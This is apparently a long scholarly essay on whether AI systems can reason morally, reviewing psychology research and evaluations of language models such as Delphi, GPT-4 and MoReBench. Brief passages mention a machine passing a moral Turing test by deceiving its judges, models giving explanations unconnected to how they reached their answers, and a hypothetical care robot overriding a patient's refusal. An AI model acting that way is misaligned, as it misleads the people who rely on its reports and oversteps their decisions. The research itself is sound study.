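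The second study repeated the devil's advocate interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement saying they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so they looked dumbfounded. But when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences. Some had also said that incest was inherently wrong but then dropped this reason, even though the absence of harm does not refute it. Asked about the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

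In the third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to disapprove. Of 53 students, 14 both believed the story's assurances and agreed that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. The researchers interviewed the four of these 14 who had nevertheless said that Julie and Mark's behaviour was not OK. One explained that he had meant only that society disapproves. Two saw the inconsistency and resolved it, one by changing her verdict on the siblings and the other by giving up the principle about harm. The fourth admitted the inconsistency but did not resolve it, so the researchers counted one dumbfounded person in 53.

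This is a damaging criticism of the original interviews, but the study does not establish that dumbfounding is as rare as one in 53. Most of the 53 either had a reason to disapprove or did not disapprove, so they could not have counted as dumbfounded. Only three people disapproved without having a reason, and one of them stayed stuck. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, pointed out that the best-known demonstration had never been peer reviewed or directly replicated. They found dumbfounding in their own studies, at rates that varied with the task and with how they measured it. In two of these studies, 20% and 16% of participants admitted to having no reasons. Including people who just declared the act wrong raises the rates to 32% and 24%.

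Even if everyone had a reason for their verdict, they may not have reached the verdict because of it. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to infer harm when they think something is wrong, so the students' disapproval may have led them to expect Julie and Mark to suffer. In the third study, the students gave their verdicts four weeks before they answered the questions about harm, so we cannot tell from the results whether the disapproval or the expectation of harm came first.

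An experiment that interferes with reasoning is better suited to this question. The web page *Moral Dumbfounding* quotes a 2008 report by Haidt and Björklund of an experiment in which they put an extra load on participants' conscious minds. The participants became more dumbfounded, but their verdicts did not change. One would expect this if conscious reasoning supplied the justifications and something else supplied the verdicts, though one result about a few unusual stories is weak evidence about moral judgement in general.

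### Defending the wrong answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to get people to explain moral views that they did not hold. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news. The statements to be reversed were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue there and came off, revealing the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to.

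The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which they had reversed. Participants caught about 47% of the reversals, counting a few that they claimed to have noticed only after the researchers explained the trick, and 69% accepted at least one. Even when people had chosen the most extreme rating, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. Participants who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. People often gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

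Their arguments cannot have led to the original ratings. The care robot with two programs, described earlier, similarly searched a library for a respectable principle to fit whatever it had already done, and language models can also give explanations that do not match how they reached an answer. If such explanations show that a machine isn't reasoning, they seem to show the same about most of the people in the park.

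But people have good grounds for trusting their own answers on a form, and anyone told that she agreed with a statement may try to work out why she would have. The experiment shows that people *can* argue sincerely for a verdict with reasons that did not produce it, but not how often they do this when nobody has tampered with their answers. Psychologists call the effect choice blindness, and *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) says that researchers have replicated it in a variety of domains.

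### Moral judgement as unconscious computation

If conscious reasoning doesn't usually produce our moral verdicts, we may compute them unconsciously. The legal scholar John Mikhail developed this idea from Noam Chomsky's work on language. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Chomsky's explanation was that they follow rules they aren't aware of. Mikhail proposed that people have a similar *moral grammar*. On his account, when people hear about an act, they unconsciously work out what caused what, what the agent intended and what was only a side effect. They then judge the act by applying rules much like those of criminal law.

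Mikhail's main examples were trolley problems. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, reports that about 80% of his students would pull the switch, while about 75% say that one should not push the man. On Mikhail's account, pushing the man is a battery that the agent uses as a means to save the five. The death in Switch is a side effect that the agent foresees but does not aim at, so a rule can permit it if the good is great enough. People could apply this distinction without having heard of it.

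A case called Loop poses a well-known difficulty for this explanation. In Loop, the side track leads back to the main one, and the trolley will stop short of the five only because it hits a large man standing on the side track. Hitting him is necessary to save the five, as it is in Footbridge. If diverting the trolley is still permissible, the difference between means and side effects cannot explain why Switch differs from Footbridge. Railton says that explanations of this kind have lost support because of Loop, and that no other analysis has won wide acceptance.

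Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, group Mikhail with Haidt because both treat moral judgement as fast, automatic and unconscious. But the two accounts have different consequences for machines. If Mikhail is right, our verdicts come from applying rules to a description of the case. MedEthEx did roughly the same, though people also construct the description themselves. Calling this "only computing" would then not distinguish a machine from a person. A good part of moral judgement would also be codifiable, in rules that nobody has yet written down.

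In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and many colleagues, including Mikhail and both Andersons, proposed a research programme based on the idea that moral judgement can be described as an algorithm. They modelled it on the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained vision as a process that transforms one kind of information into another, and tried to describe that process precisely enough to program it. His approach helped researchers both to build machines that recognise objects and to understand human sight. Awad and colleagues hope to do the same for ethics by building machines that behave acceptably and describing human moral judgement in computational terms.

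One of their examples of a formal account is *universalization*, which people may use when no existing rule covers a case. A person using it estimates how many people would want to do the act and be in a position to do it, then estimates how good or bad the results would be if they all did, and judges from that how acceptable the act is. Suppose a man wants to sleep in a chair beside his wife's hospital bed. If two families on the ward would like to do this, the results are harmless and the act is acceptable. If forty would, the nurses could not reach the beds, so the act is unacceptable even if he is the only one who has asked. Powers's Kantian machine would have checked his maxim for a contradiction, but this procedure only requires counting people and estimating consequences.

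Awad and colleagues also propose a computational version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium. In a kidney exchange, for example, an algorithm may have to choose among several ways to arrange the largest possible number of transplants. Suppose it favours patients in better general health. If tests showed that this disadvantages poor people, who more often have other illnesses, the researchers would change the rule and test it again. They could also decide that an intuition was mistaken, which MedEthEx could never do. But people decide whether to give up the rule or the intuition, after what Awad and colleagues call "collective reflection and cooperative scientific work".

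A critic can accept all of this as science and still deny that people compute their verdicts. Meteorologists predict storms with computer models, but a storm does not compute its path. A formula that predicts people's judgements might likewise describe a process that is not a computation. Even if the process is a computation, the critic can draw a reply from the comparison with Marr. A machine that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous may have no visual experience, and someone who thinks that moral judgement depends on feeling will say that a program could similarly match our verdicts without feeling anything.

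### Intuitions that respond to reasons

Railton argues that a quick moral verdict can respond to the morally relevant features of a situation, if the person has learned to detect them. Haidt's contrast between intuition and reasoning makes it easy to suppose that such a verdict is a mere reaction. Railton describes an intuition as an assessment that is usually fast and effortless, and that feels compelling although we have little insight into how we reached it and may be unable to justify it.

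Railton supports this with research on young children. By the end of their first year, infants have begun to use situational cues to tell intentional actions from accidents, and respond differently to each. In their second year, they will try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without encouragement or reward. At three or four, children in a range of cultures resist a rule from an adult in authority if they think it too harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. Adults did not explicitly teach them most of this. He thinks that children learn it much as they learn how objects behave, by forming expectations, noticing when these fail, and building better models of the people around them.

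On this view a moral grammar need not be innate. Railton argues that children hear a great deal of language, and that machines have learned grammatical structure from large bodies of text by fairly general methods. He offers both points against the older view that children hear too little language to learn its structure without a special module in the brain. He also takes brain imaging to suggest that moral judgement relies on networks we use for many other things, such as imagining the future and working out what others think, though he warns that it is too early for a definitive picture. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, similarly treat moral judgement as a skill people develop in classifying acts in context.

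Suppose an experienced nurse walks into a patient's kitchen, hears the patient refuse her tablets, and feels at once that something is wrong. The nurse can explain why only later, when she recalls that the breakfast was untouched and the curtains were still closed. On Haidt's account, she may have made up this explanation afterwards. Railton can say that she was responding to these signs all along. We cannot tell from her report which is true, but we might be able to tell from her behaviour over time. If closed curtains and uneaten meals regularly worry her, and a patient's accent or untidy house does not, her intuition is sensitive to things that matter.

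People also learn prejudices from experience. Railton notes that infants become more oriented towards people they regard as members of their own group as they learn more about social relations. A prejudiced judgment feels as immediate and compelling as a perceptive one, so an intuition learned from experience may not respond to good reasons.

Railton asks whether general methods of learning could enable an artificial system to extract the morally relevant structure of situations from human interactions, as they had with the structure of language. He doesn't think the system would need human feelings, provided it could model what people want and feel and give their goals weight for their own sake. If he is right, a network that answers instantly, without applying any principle it could state, might still be responding to reasons. But a child learns while depending on other people, cooperating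 with them and finding out what happens when she hurts them. Whether a machine could learn the same things without living that way is an empirical question that his evidence about children does not answer.

### The argument from parity

Defenders of the computational stance can use these findings to argue that their critics apply a double standard. People often reach moral verdicts without consciously reasoning first, and the reasons they give afterwards are sometimes not the real ones, yet we still count people as capable of moral reasoning. Defenders can therefore argue that it is unfair to deny that a machine reasons morally just because it didn't consciously deliberate or because its explanation was inaccurate.

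This is a good reply to anyone who requires conscious deliberation before every verdict, since no human being meets that standard. But it only removes one objection to the claim that machines reason morally. It doesn't support the claim, since the robot that chooses at random doesn't deliberate either. To show that a machine is like the experienced nurse, one would need evidence that its verdicts respond to the right features of the case, and facts about human psychology can't provide that.

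Critics can also base their standard on what people are able to do rather than on what they usually do. Two of the students Royzman and colleagues interviewed each noticed a conflict between their own views and gave one up. Guarini thought a moral agent needs this kind of self-correction. Haidt would say that people seldom do it on their own, but people can need an ability they seldom use. A machine that could not correct itself in this way would lack something important that people have, however quickly both reach their ordinary verdicts.

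Evidence about how people reach their verdicts does not weaken Sparrow's argument from remorse, because remorse comes after the verdict. The nurse may have judged in an instant and still lie awake wondering whether she wronged her patient.

People can also answer for a judgement, even when they thought of their reasons afterwards. If the nurse tells a colleague that she accepted a refusal because the patient understood the risks, the colleague can later ask why she overrode another patient who understood them just as well. She then has to find a relevant difference or admit a mistake. A reason that played no part in her first decision can therefore come to govern later ones. A machine could do something comparable if the reasons it gave constrained what it did afterwards, and engineers could check whether they did. A critic like Véliz would say that the machine still had no stake in being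 right.

Finally, someone might accept the parity but draw the opposite conclusion, that people often fail to reason morally too. Haidt insisted that he was describing how people judge, not how they should, and he cited evidence that following moral intuitions can lead to disastrous public policy. We already expect more than a quick intuition when a decision is serious. Judges have to give their reasons, and hospitals refer hard cases to ethics committees. A robot that can override a patient's refusal is making a serious decision, so it makes more sense to compare it with a careful committee than with a student reacting to a strange story.

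## How well language models judge moral cases

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Fifty years later Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted it to ethics. In their *moral Turing test*, the conversation is about right and wrong, and the machine passes if judges cannot reliably distinguish its answers from a person's. People could agree on the result even if they disagreed about what morality is.

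One flaw is that judges could identify the machine because it behaves better than people usually do. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version. Judges read descriptions of pairs of actions in morally significant situations, one action taken by a person and the other by a machine, and say which was less moral. The machine passes unless they pick its action significantly more often than the person's. Over 200 pairs, a machine picked 104 times would pass, and one picked 130 times would fail. Since the judges compare only actions, the machine does not have to be able to explain what it did.

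The three also pointed out that human conduct is a low standard. The Andersons suggested instead comparing the machine's decisions, and the principles behind them, with those of a trained ethicist.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that the moral Turing test is flawed because it rests on imitation. A machine might pass by deceiving the judges, or by sounding right while reasoning badly. A machine that could behave better than people might even have to behave worse to pass. They wanted verification instead, which means designing the machine's reasoning openly enough for engineers to predict its behavior. The comparative version of the test avoids part of this objection, since a machine can pass it without seeming human, but judges still learn nothing about how the machine reasons. The moral Turing test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*.

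Verification suits a program like MedEthEx, but nobody can extract a principle from the billions of numbers in a language model, so researchers have mostly tested these models by looking at their answers.

### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a language model called Delphi online. Visitors typed in a situation and received a short verdict, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and their colleagues had trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements, most of them about everyday life. When people checked its verdicts on new cases, they agreed with up to 92.1%, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model without this training. Delphi's verdicts could also change with morally relevant details. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

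Visitors soon got much worse answers from Delphi, including approval of genocide if it made everybody happy. It labelled a white man walking towards you at night as okay and a black man doing so as concerning. When the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether he should kill one person to save a hundred others, the answer was yes. It changed to no when he raised the number to 101.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues published a critical reply within weeks. They objected that Delphi's makers had recorded what crowd workers tended to think and used it to build a system that told people what was right. Averaging the workers' answers also hid their disagreements and made the majority's opinion look like a moral standard. The proposal to let a machine learn ethics from the web had faced much the same problem in 2005. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Delphi's makers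 describe the system more modestly, as one trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants. They acknowledge its biases and its limited awareness of other cultures, and recommend combining learned verdicts with explicit principles.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, make a related criticism by comparing ethics with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. The comparison is imperfect, because mathematicians can show that the popular answer is wrong, while in ethics there is often no agreed way to do so. But nobody needs a theory of ethics to see that something is wrong with a system whose verdict on killing changes when the killing would save one more life. Kilov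 and colleagues also cite 2022 work in which Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman reversed language models' moral verdicts by rewording cases without changing anything morally important.

### GPT-4 in the moral Turing test

By 2024 researchers could run something close to the original test. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) recruited a representative sample of 299 American adults. The participants read ten pairs of written answers about why some action was morally right or wrong, according to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*. One answer in each pair came from a person and the other from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. The participants first rated the answers without knowing that any came from a machine, and they rated GPT-4's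 higher on almost every dimension, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the writer seemed.

The researchers then told the participants that one answer in each pair was a computer's and asked which it was. The participants did significantly better than chance, so GPT-4 failed. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized its answers because they seemed better than the people's, though they allow for other explanations. Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed the comparative version because a machine could fail the original test in this way. GPT-4's ratings suggest that it would have passed a comparative test. But that would have tested how well it wrote about other people's conduct, whereas Allen and his colleagues had wanted judges to compare what people and machines do.

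The people whose answers GPT-4 surpassed were not experts. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared a language model with an expert ethicist, which was closer to what the Andersons had wanted. Zhu and Lazar (2026) write in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the model could rival the ethicist "in perceived moral expertise". This shows that people find such answers impressive, which also worried Aharoni and colleagues. If people think a machine's moral advice is better than a person's, they may follow it without noticing when it is harmful.

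### Finding what matters

In most of these tests, the morally relevant details had already been picked out for the model. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluated language models' moral competence. By its count, only one gave models raw information from which they had to extract the morally relevant details. Three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed to know more before judging. Fifty-two compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, while only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. The distinction matters because reasonable people often disagree about moral cases.

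A researcher might describe the refused medicine like this: "A competent patient refuses a life-saving drug because she believes a false rumour. Should her carer respect her decision?" The words "competent", "life-saving" and "false" give the reader most of the relevant facts, and the question identifies the conflict. A carer's notes from the same morning might say that it had rained, the woman's sister had phoned about a neighbour who went blind, the radio was too loud, the tablets were white this week, and two of them were still in the box. A reader has to work out that the phone call may explain the refusal and that the radio probably doesn't.

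Kilov and colleagues tested how much this difference matters. They asked people and models to identify the morally relevant features of each case, state how important each feature was, explain why it mattered, reach an overall judgement, and list what further information would help. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, all in use in early 2025 and since superseded.

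The first experiment used twelve short cases from published research. Twenty-two people without philosophical training answered three cases each, and the researchers chose the best human answer to each case. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs and said which was better at each of the five tasks. The researchers turned these choices into scores with a standard method, the Bradley–Terry model. If two systems have scores *a* and *b*, the model's estimate of how often people will prefer the first is

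1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The human answers scored 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying the relevant features, which means people would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. Three other models also did significantly better than the human answers on this task, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks.

For the second experiment, the researchers took new cases from an unpublished collection of 351 stories. They had GPT-4o rewrite thirty of them to remove morally loaded language and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, and an expert in moral philosophy chose the best twelve. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the human answers at identifying which features mattered, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well. Claude fell furthest, to −0.35. People would have preferred Claude's answer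 to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and about 41% in the second. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. But no model differed significantly from people in explaining why the features mattered or in reaching a clear conclusion, and Gemini was better at identifying what further information was needed.

Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal". The pattern is striking, but the differences are moderate, and the models were compared with the best of several human answers each time, so an average person might have done no better than Claude. The new cases also differed from the old ones in more than one way. Models may have done well in the first experiment partly because the published cases were in their training data, whereas the new ones could not have been. To separate memory from discernment, the researchers would have needed to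 test each new story with and without the irrelevant details.

Nine professional philosophers supplied answers for the second experiment, and these did no better than untrained people's answers on any of the five tasks. Perhaps philosophers are no better at this, or perhaps judges without their training don't recognise what is better about their answers. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the judges, and suggest that future studies could have a model rephrase the human answers. On average, about 73% of judges agreed with the majority about a given comparison, so they were responding to something consistent, but it could have been style.

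### Writing the marking scheme

Zhu and Lazar think that papers like the one by Kilov and colleagues, which Lazar also worked on, have made language models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. They mainly criticize MoReBench, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas that Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025. Philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each dilemma, usually with ten to thirty criteria. A typical criterion might be whether an answer considers the patient's understanding of her illness. Another model then decides whether each answer meets each criterion. Strong models had scored only around 60–75%.

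Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers wrote marking schemes listing everything a good answer might mention, whereas the models wrote answers, and a sensible answer to a dilemma leaves many things out. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas and had an automated judge check how much of each human scheme the model's scheme covered.

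| Model | Share of the human scheme covered by the model's own scheme (%) | Score of the model's ordinary answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The top three are frontier models, among the most capable when Zhu and Lazar chose them. They can evidently identify far more of what matters in these dilemmas than they did in their ordinary answers. The other four are much smaller, and their results are harder to interpret. LLaMA 3.1 8B covered more of the human schemes than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its ordinary answers were much worse. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the necessary moral knowledge. One could also conclude that listing considerations is an easy part of moral reasoning.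 A student who lists everything that could matter will cover most of the teacher's list, even without knowing which points should decide the case.

The models' schemes also included points that the philosophers had missed. Zhu and Lazar compared schemes by eleven models on 100 dilemmas, chosen because the philosophers' schemes seemed to contain the most points of their own. They counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only a philosopher had made. However, 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting both sides fairly. These are good qualities in an essay, but Zhu and Lazar accept that some of them may not be substantive moral considerations. Of the extra points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the models made 1,448 and the philosophers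 1,330. The philosophers made more points about consequences specific to the case and about general duties, while the models made more about deception and dignity.

Lastly, Zhu and Lazar argue that the original scores were low partly because the philosophers' criteria were too demanding. A philosopher might require a "suitable and humane" solution, for example, while a model's criterion on the same point required only one of the two. In 5,181 pairs of criteria on the same or closely related points, the models' answers met the human-written criterion 81.4% of the time and the model-written one 89.4% of the time. Under MoReBench's own instructions, criteria should be general enough for most good answers to meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite the criteria that broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The rewrite altered 44% of the criteria, and the average score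 of thirteen models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

Two of the models tested also revised the marking scheme, which is a little awkward, although neither gained noticeably more than the others. A bigger problem is that the revised test hardly distinguishes between models. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest, scored 89.0%, while the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2%. This may mean that all these models are good at basic moral analysis, or that the criteria have become so general that a mediocre answer can satisfy them. Zhu and Lazar concede that marking schemes of this kind cannot check whether an answer's recommendation follows from its reasons. They also note that no people wrote ordinary answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether even a score of 60% is better or worse than a person would get.

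### Why the two results differ

The two papers reach such different conclusions partly because they tested different models. Kilov and colleagues used models about a year older than the newest ones Zhu and Lazar used, a long time in this field. But age does not fully explain the difference, because Zhu and Lazar's small models were no newer than those Kilov and colleagues used and still covered more than four-fifths of the philosophers' points.

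The tasks differed more. Kilov and colleagues' second experiment required a model to find the few important facts in a story full of unimportant ones. MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully written, so there is much less to ignore, and a marking scheme is supposed to be long. A model that is good at thinking of relevant considerations but poor at leaving out irrelevant ones would do well in Zhu and Lazar's experiment but badly in Kilov and colleagues' second one.

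The two studies' scoring methods would also produce this difference. Kilov and colleagues had people choose the better of two answers, so a long answer that buried the main point could lose to a short one that stated it clearly. Zhu and Lazar measured the share of the philosophers' points that appeared in the model's list, and trivial points in the list do not lower that share.

The results are therefore compatible. Zhu and Lazar have shown that low scores on MoReBench were poor evidence of weak moral reasoning, and that language models can list most of what philosophers consider relevant in a well-described dilemma. Their work does not establish that models can do this when the description is poor, and they acknowledge that a model may write good marking schemes and still fail in messier settings. Some recent evidence suggests that irrelevant material remains a problem. Shaw and colleagues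 (2026), cited by Zhu and Lazar, found that incidental emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

A better experiment would give the newest models and a group of people the same new stories, each in a short and a cluttered version, and ask for only the three facts that matter most. If the models chose as well as the people in both versions, Kilov and colleagues' reversal would no longer hold for current systems.

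### Who describes the case

Language models can describe a case for themselves, which people had to do for MedEthEx and SIROCCO. A model can take the carer's notes as they are, suggest that the telephone call explains the refusal, and propose asking the pharmacy about the white tablets, without being told in advance that rumours or the colour of tablets might matter. It may miss the point or dwell on the radio, but in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, three of the six models gave answers to this kind of task that were about as good as the best human ones.

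This counts against one assumption behind the early form of the computational stance, that people would have to choose the relevant features before a machine could calculate anything. It also largely answers the objection Moor thought was probably the most serious, that computers lack common sense, at least when someone has put the facts into words. A robot in the woman's kitchen would not have the facts in writing. Zhu and Lazar cite work from 2025 in which Rezaei and colleagues tested models on videos filmed from a person's point of view. The best models were far worse than people at understanding which social norms applied.

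The Andersons held that a machine should cite the principle it follows. Language models give good verdicts in many cases without being given a principle, so a machine evidently doesn't need an explicit one to produce acceptable moral outputs. But the Andersons wanted the principle so that people could understand and check what the machine was doing. A model's list of considerations helps with that only if those considerations affected its verdict, and none of these experiments tested whether they did.

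People who hold that machines only compute can accept all these results, since picking out the relevant facts is a further computation. The results do count somewhat against Weizenbaum's idea that judgement requires living a human life. The models have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and they seem to have learned from it much of what he thought could only come from experience. He could still say that they know what people have written about fear without knowing fear. The results don't affect Véliz's view that moral agents have to be able to feel, or Sparrow's argument from remorse.

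This evidence best supports the modest claim that computing is enough for treating patients decently, but that claim is about conduct. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found only two that placed models in interactive situations where they had to act. They think that language models' understanding of moral concepts is much better than their behaviour, and that further training could use this understanding to improve their behaviour. A care robot might write an excellent analysis of the woman's refusal and then call the doctor anyway. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to compare machines' actions with people's, as Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000.

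## Do a model's stated reasons produce its verdicts?

A language model that advises accepting the woman's refusal will usually give reasons, such as that she understands what the drug does and has a right to decide for herself. These reasons could be excellent and still have played no part in producing the advice, like the principles that the two-program robot looked up after it had acted. Philosophers ask whether an agent acts for the right reasons, and part of that question can be tested here by changing the case so that the woman does not understand what the drug does and checking whether the model's advice changes.

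Unlike MedEthEx, a language model has no written rule about autonomy for an engineer to adjust. Researchers can still change the facts of the case or the text the model writes before it answers, or look for internal states that represent the relevant fact.

### Performance and competence

In 2026 Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, published a plan in *Nature* for testing language models' moral abilities. Their main distinction, as explained by UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at co-author Joshua May's university, is between moral performance and moral competence. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Freire and colleagues point out that the terms come from Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from her use of it. We readily explain people's good performance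 by their competence, but a language model could give good answers without being competent.

Haas and colleagues call this the *facsimile problem*. Ethicists have written a great deal about patients who refuse treatment, so a model may have learned both the usual verdict and the usual reasons for it. It could then repeat them, as a student might repeat a memorised essay. Standard cases cannot distinguish repetition from understanding, because either can produce a good answer. Haas and colleagues therefore want tests designed to show when a model is incompetent, using new cases for which a memorised answer would be wrong. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

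Moral cases also contain many considerations that interact. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but it may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent model has to respond to the party and ignore the day, so the tests should vary both. They should also vary the question's wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when they had to write a short reply instead of choosing from a list.

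The last difficulty is pluralism, which the two accounts of the paper describe differently. UAB Reporter presents it as variation in moral norms between cultures and areas of life, while Freire and colleagues present it as a model's ability to answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. A model that gives a patient's family a larger say where patients expect this may still be competent. But if it argues like Kant in one conversation and like Bentham in the next about the same case, it is hard to tell which considerations its verdicts rest on.

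May does not believe present systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The paper proposes tests but does not report that models failed them, so the evidence has to come from other work.

### The language of the highest stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages of moral development, from avoiding punishment and pursuing one's own interests, through meeting expectations and keeping rules, to appealing to abstract principles. He asked people about dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored the reasons they gave.

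Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, put six such dilemmas to 13 language models and had another model assign each of more than 600 answers to a stage. It placed 86% of the answers in Stages 5 and 6, where the researchers expect about 20% of human answers, and 10% in Stage 4, where they expect about half. The models scored much the same whether the researchers asked directly, told them to reason step by step, or told them to answer as a moral philosopher. Even the small Ministral 8B averaged 5.17, so a model evidently needs little ability to sound principled.

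Most models gave reasons whose stage broadly matched the act they chose. But some, notably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage reasons alongside choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of Stages 3 and 4. They call this "moral decoupling", and suggest that training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without what normally underlies it.

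Kohlberg's scale is not a fair way to show this. Kasat and colleagues treat the difference from ordinary people as a sign of imitation, but a machine that reasoned better than most people would differ from them too. The moral Turing test had the same flaw. A machine's reasoning also need not be fake just because it didn't develop in stages, as a child's does. Kasat and colleagues also take a model's similar scores on different dilemmas as evidence that it isn't responding to the dilemmas. But someone who pays close attention to how two dilemmas differ may still be at Stage 5 on both, appealing to a right to life in one and to the value of trust in the other.

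The mismatch between reasons and choices is weaker evidence because it is unclear what makes a choice "Stage 3". In Kohlberg's theory, people at the same stage can disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists contest the scale, and that their argument may be circular, since developers train models to produce the sort of language the scale rewards. The models that did the scoring had similar training. The paper is also inconsistent in places. One caption gives the models' divergence from the human distribution as between about 0.20 and 0.76, while another gives it as above 0.60 for every model. The study is good evidence that principled language is a poor sign of principled reasoning, but it doesn't show that the principles have no effect on the models' choices.

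### Coherence without an answer key

Two papers of September 2026 from the Aithos Research Foundation in Amsterdam avoid comparing models with people. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, reason that whatever values a model is supposed to follow, its verdicts must at least be coherent. They set four conditions:

- *Stability*: rewording a case without changing any morally relevant fact should not change the verdict.
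- *Monotonicity*: as a single stake rises, such as the harm from a chemical spill, the model may change its verdict but should not change back.
- *Decisiveness*: the model should not choose one way half the time and the other way the other half.
- *Pareto viability*: if added facts make one option better for everybody, and everyone in authority permits it, the model should take it.

They score each condition and combine the scores as a geometric mean:

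C = (S × M × D × P)^¼

Decisiveness, for example, is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the levels of the stake, where *p* is how often the model takes a given action. If *p* is 0.5, the score is 0, and if *p* is 0.9, it is 0.64. Pareto viability is 2*c* − 1, where *c* is the share of clear cases the model gets right. A negative score counts as 0.

Nine models acted as agents in three simulated jobs. In the first, the model had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak despite instructions to wait for legal review. In the second, it could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer, and in the third, it could answer a question about data privacy or just send a link. Each job came in five wordings and at five levels of stakes. The researchers ran each ambiguous combination 100 times, and also ran versions in which extra facts settled the matter.

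No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed the rate of choosing an action by more than 50 percentage points at least once. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the privacy question.

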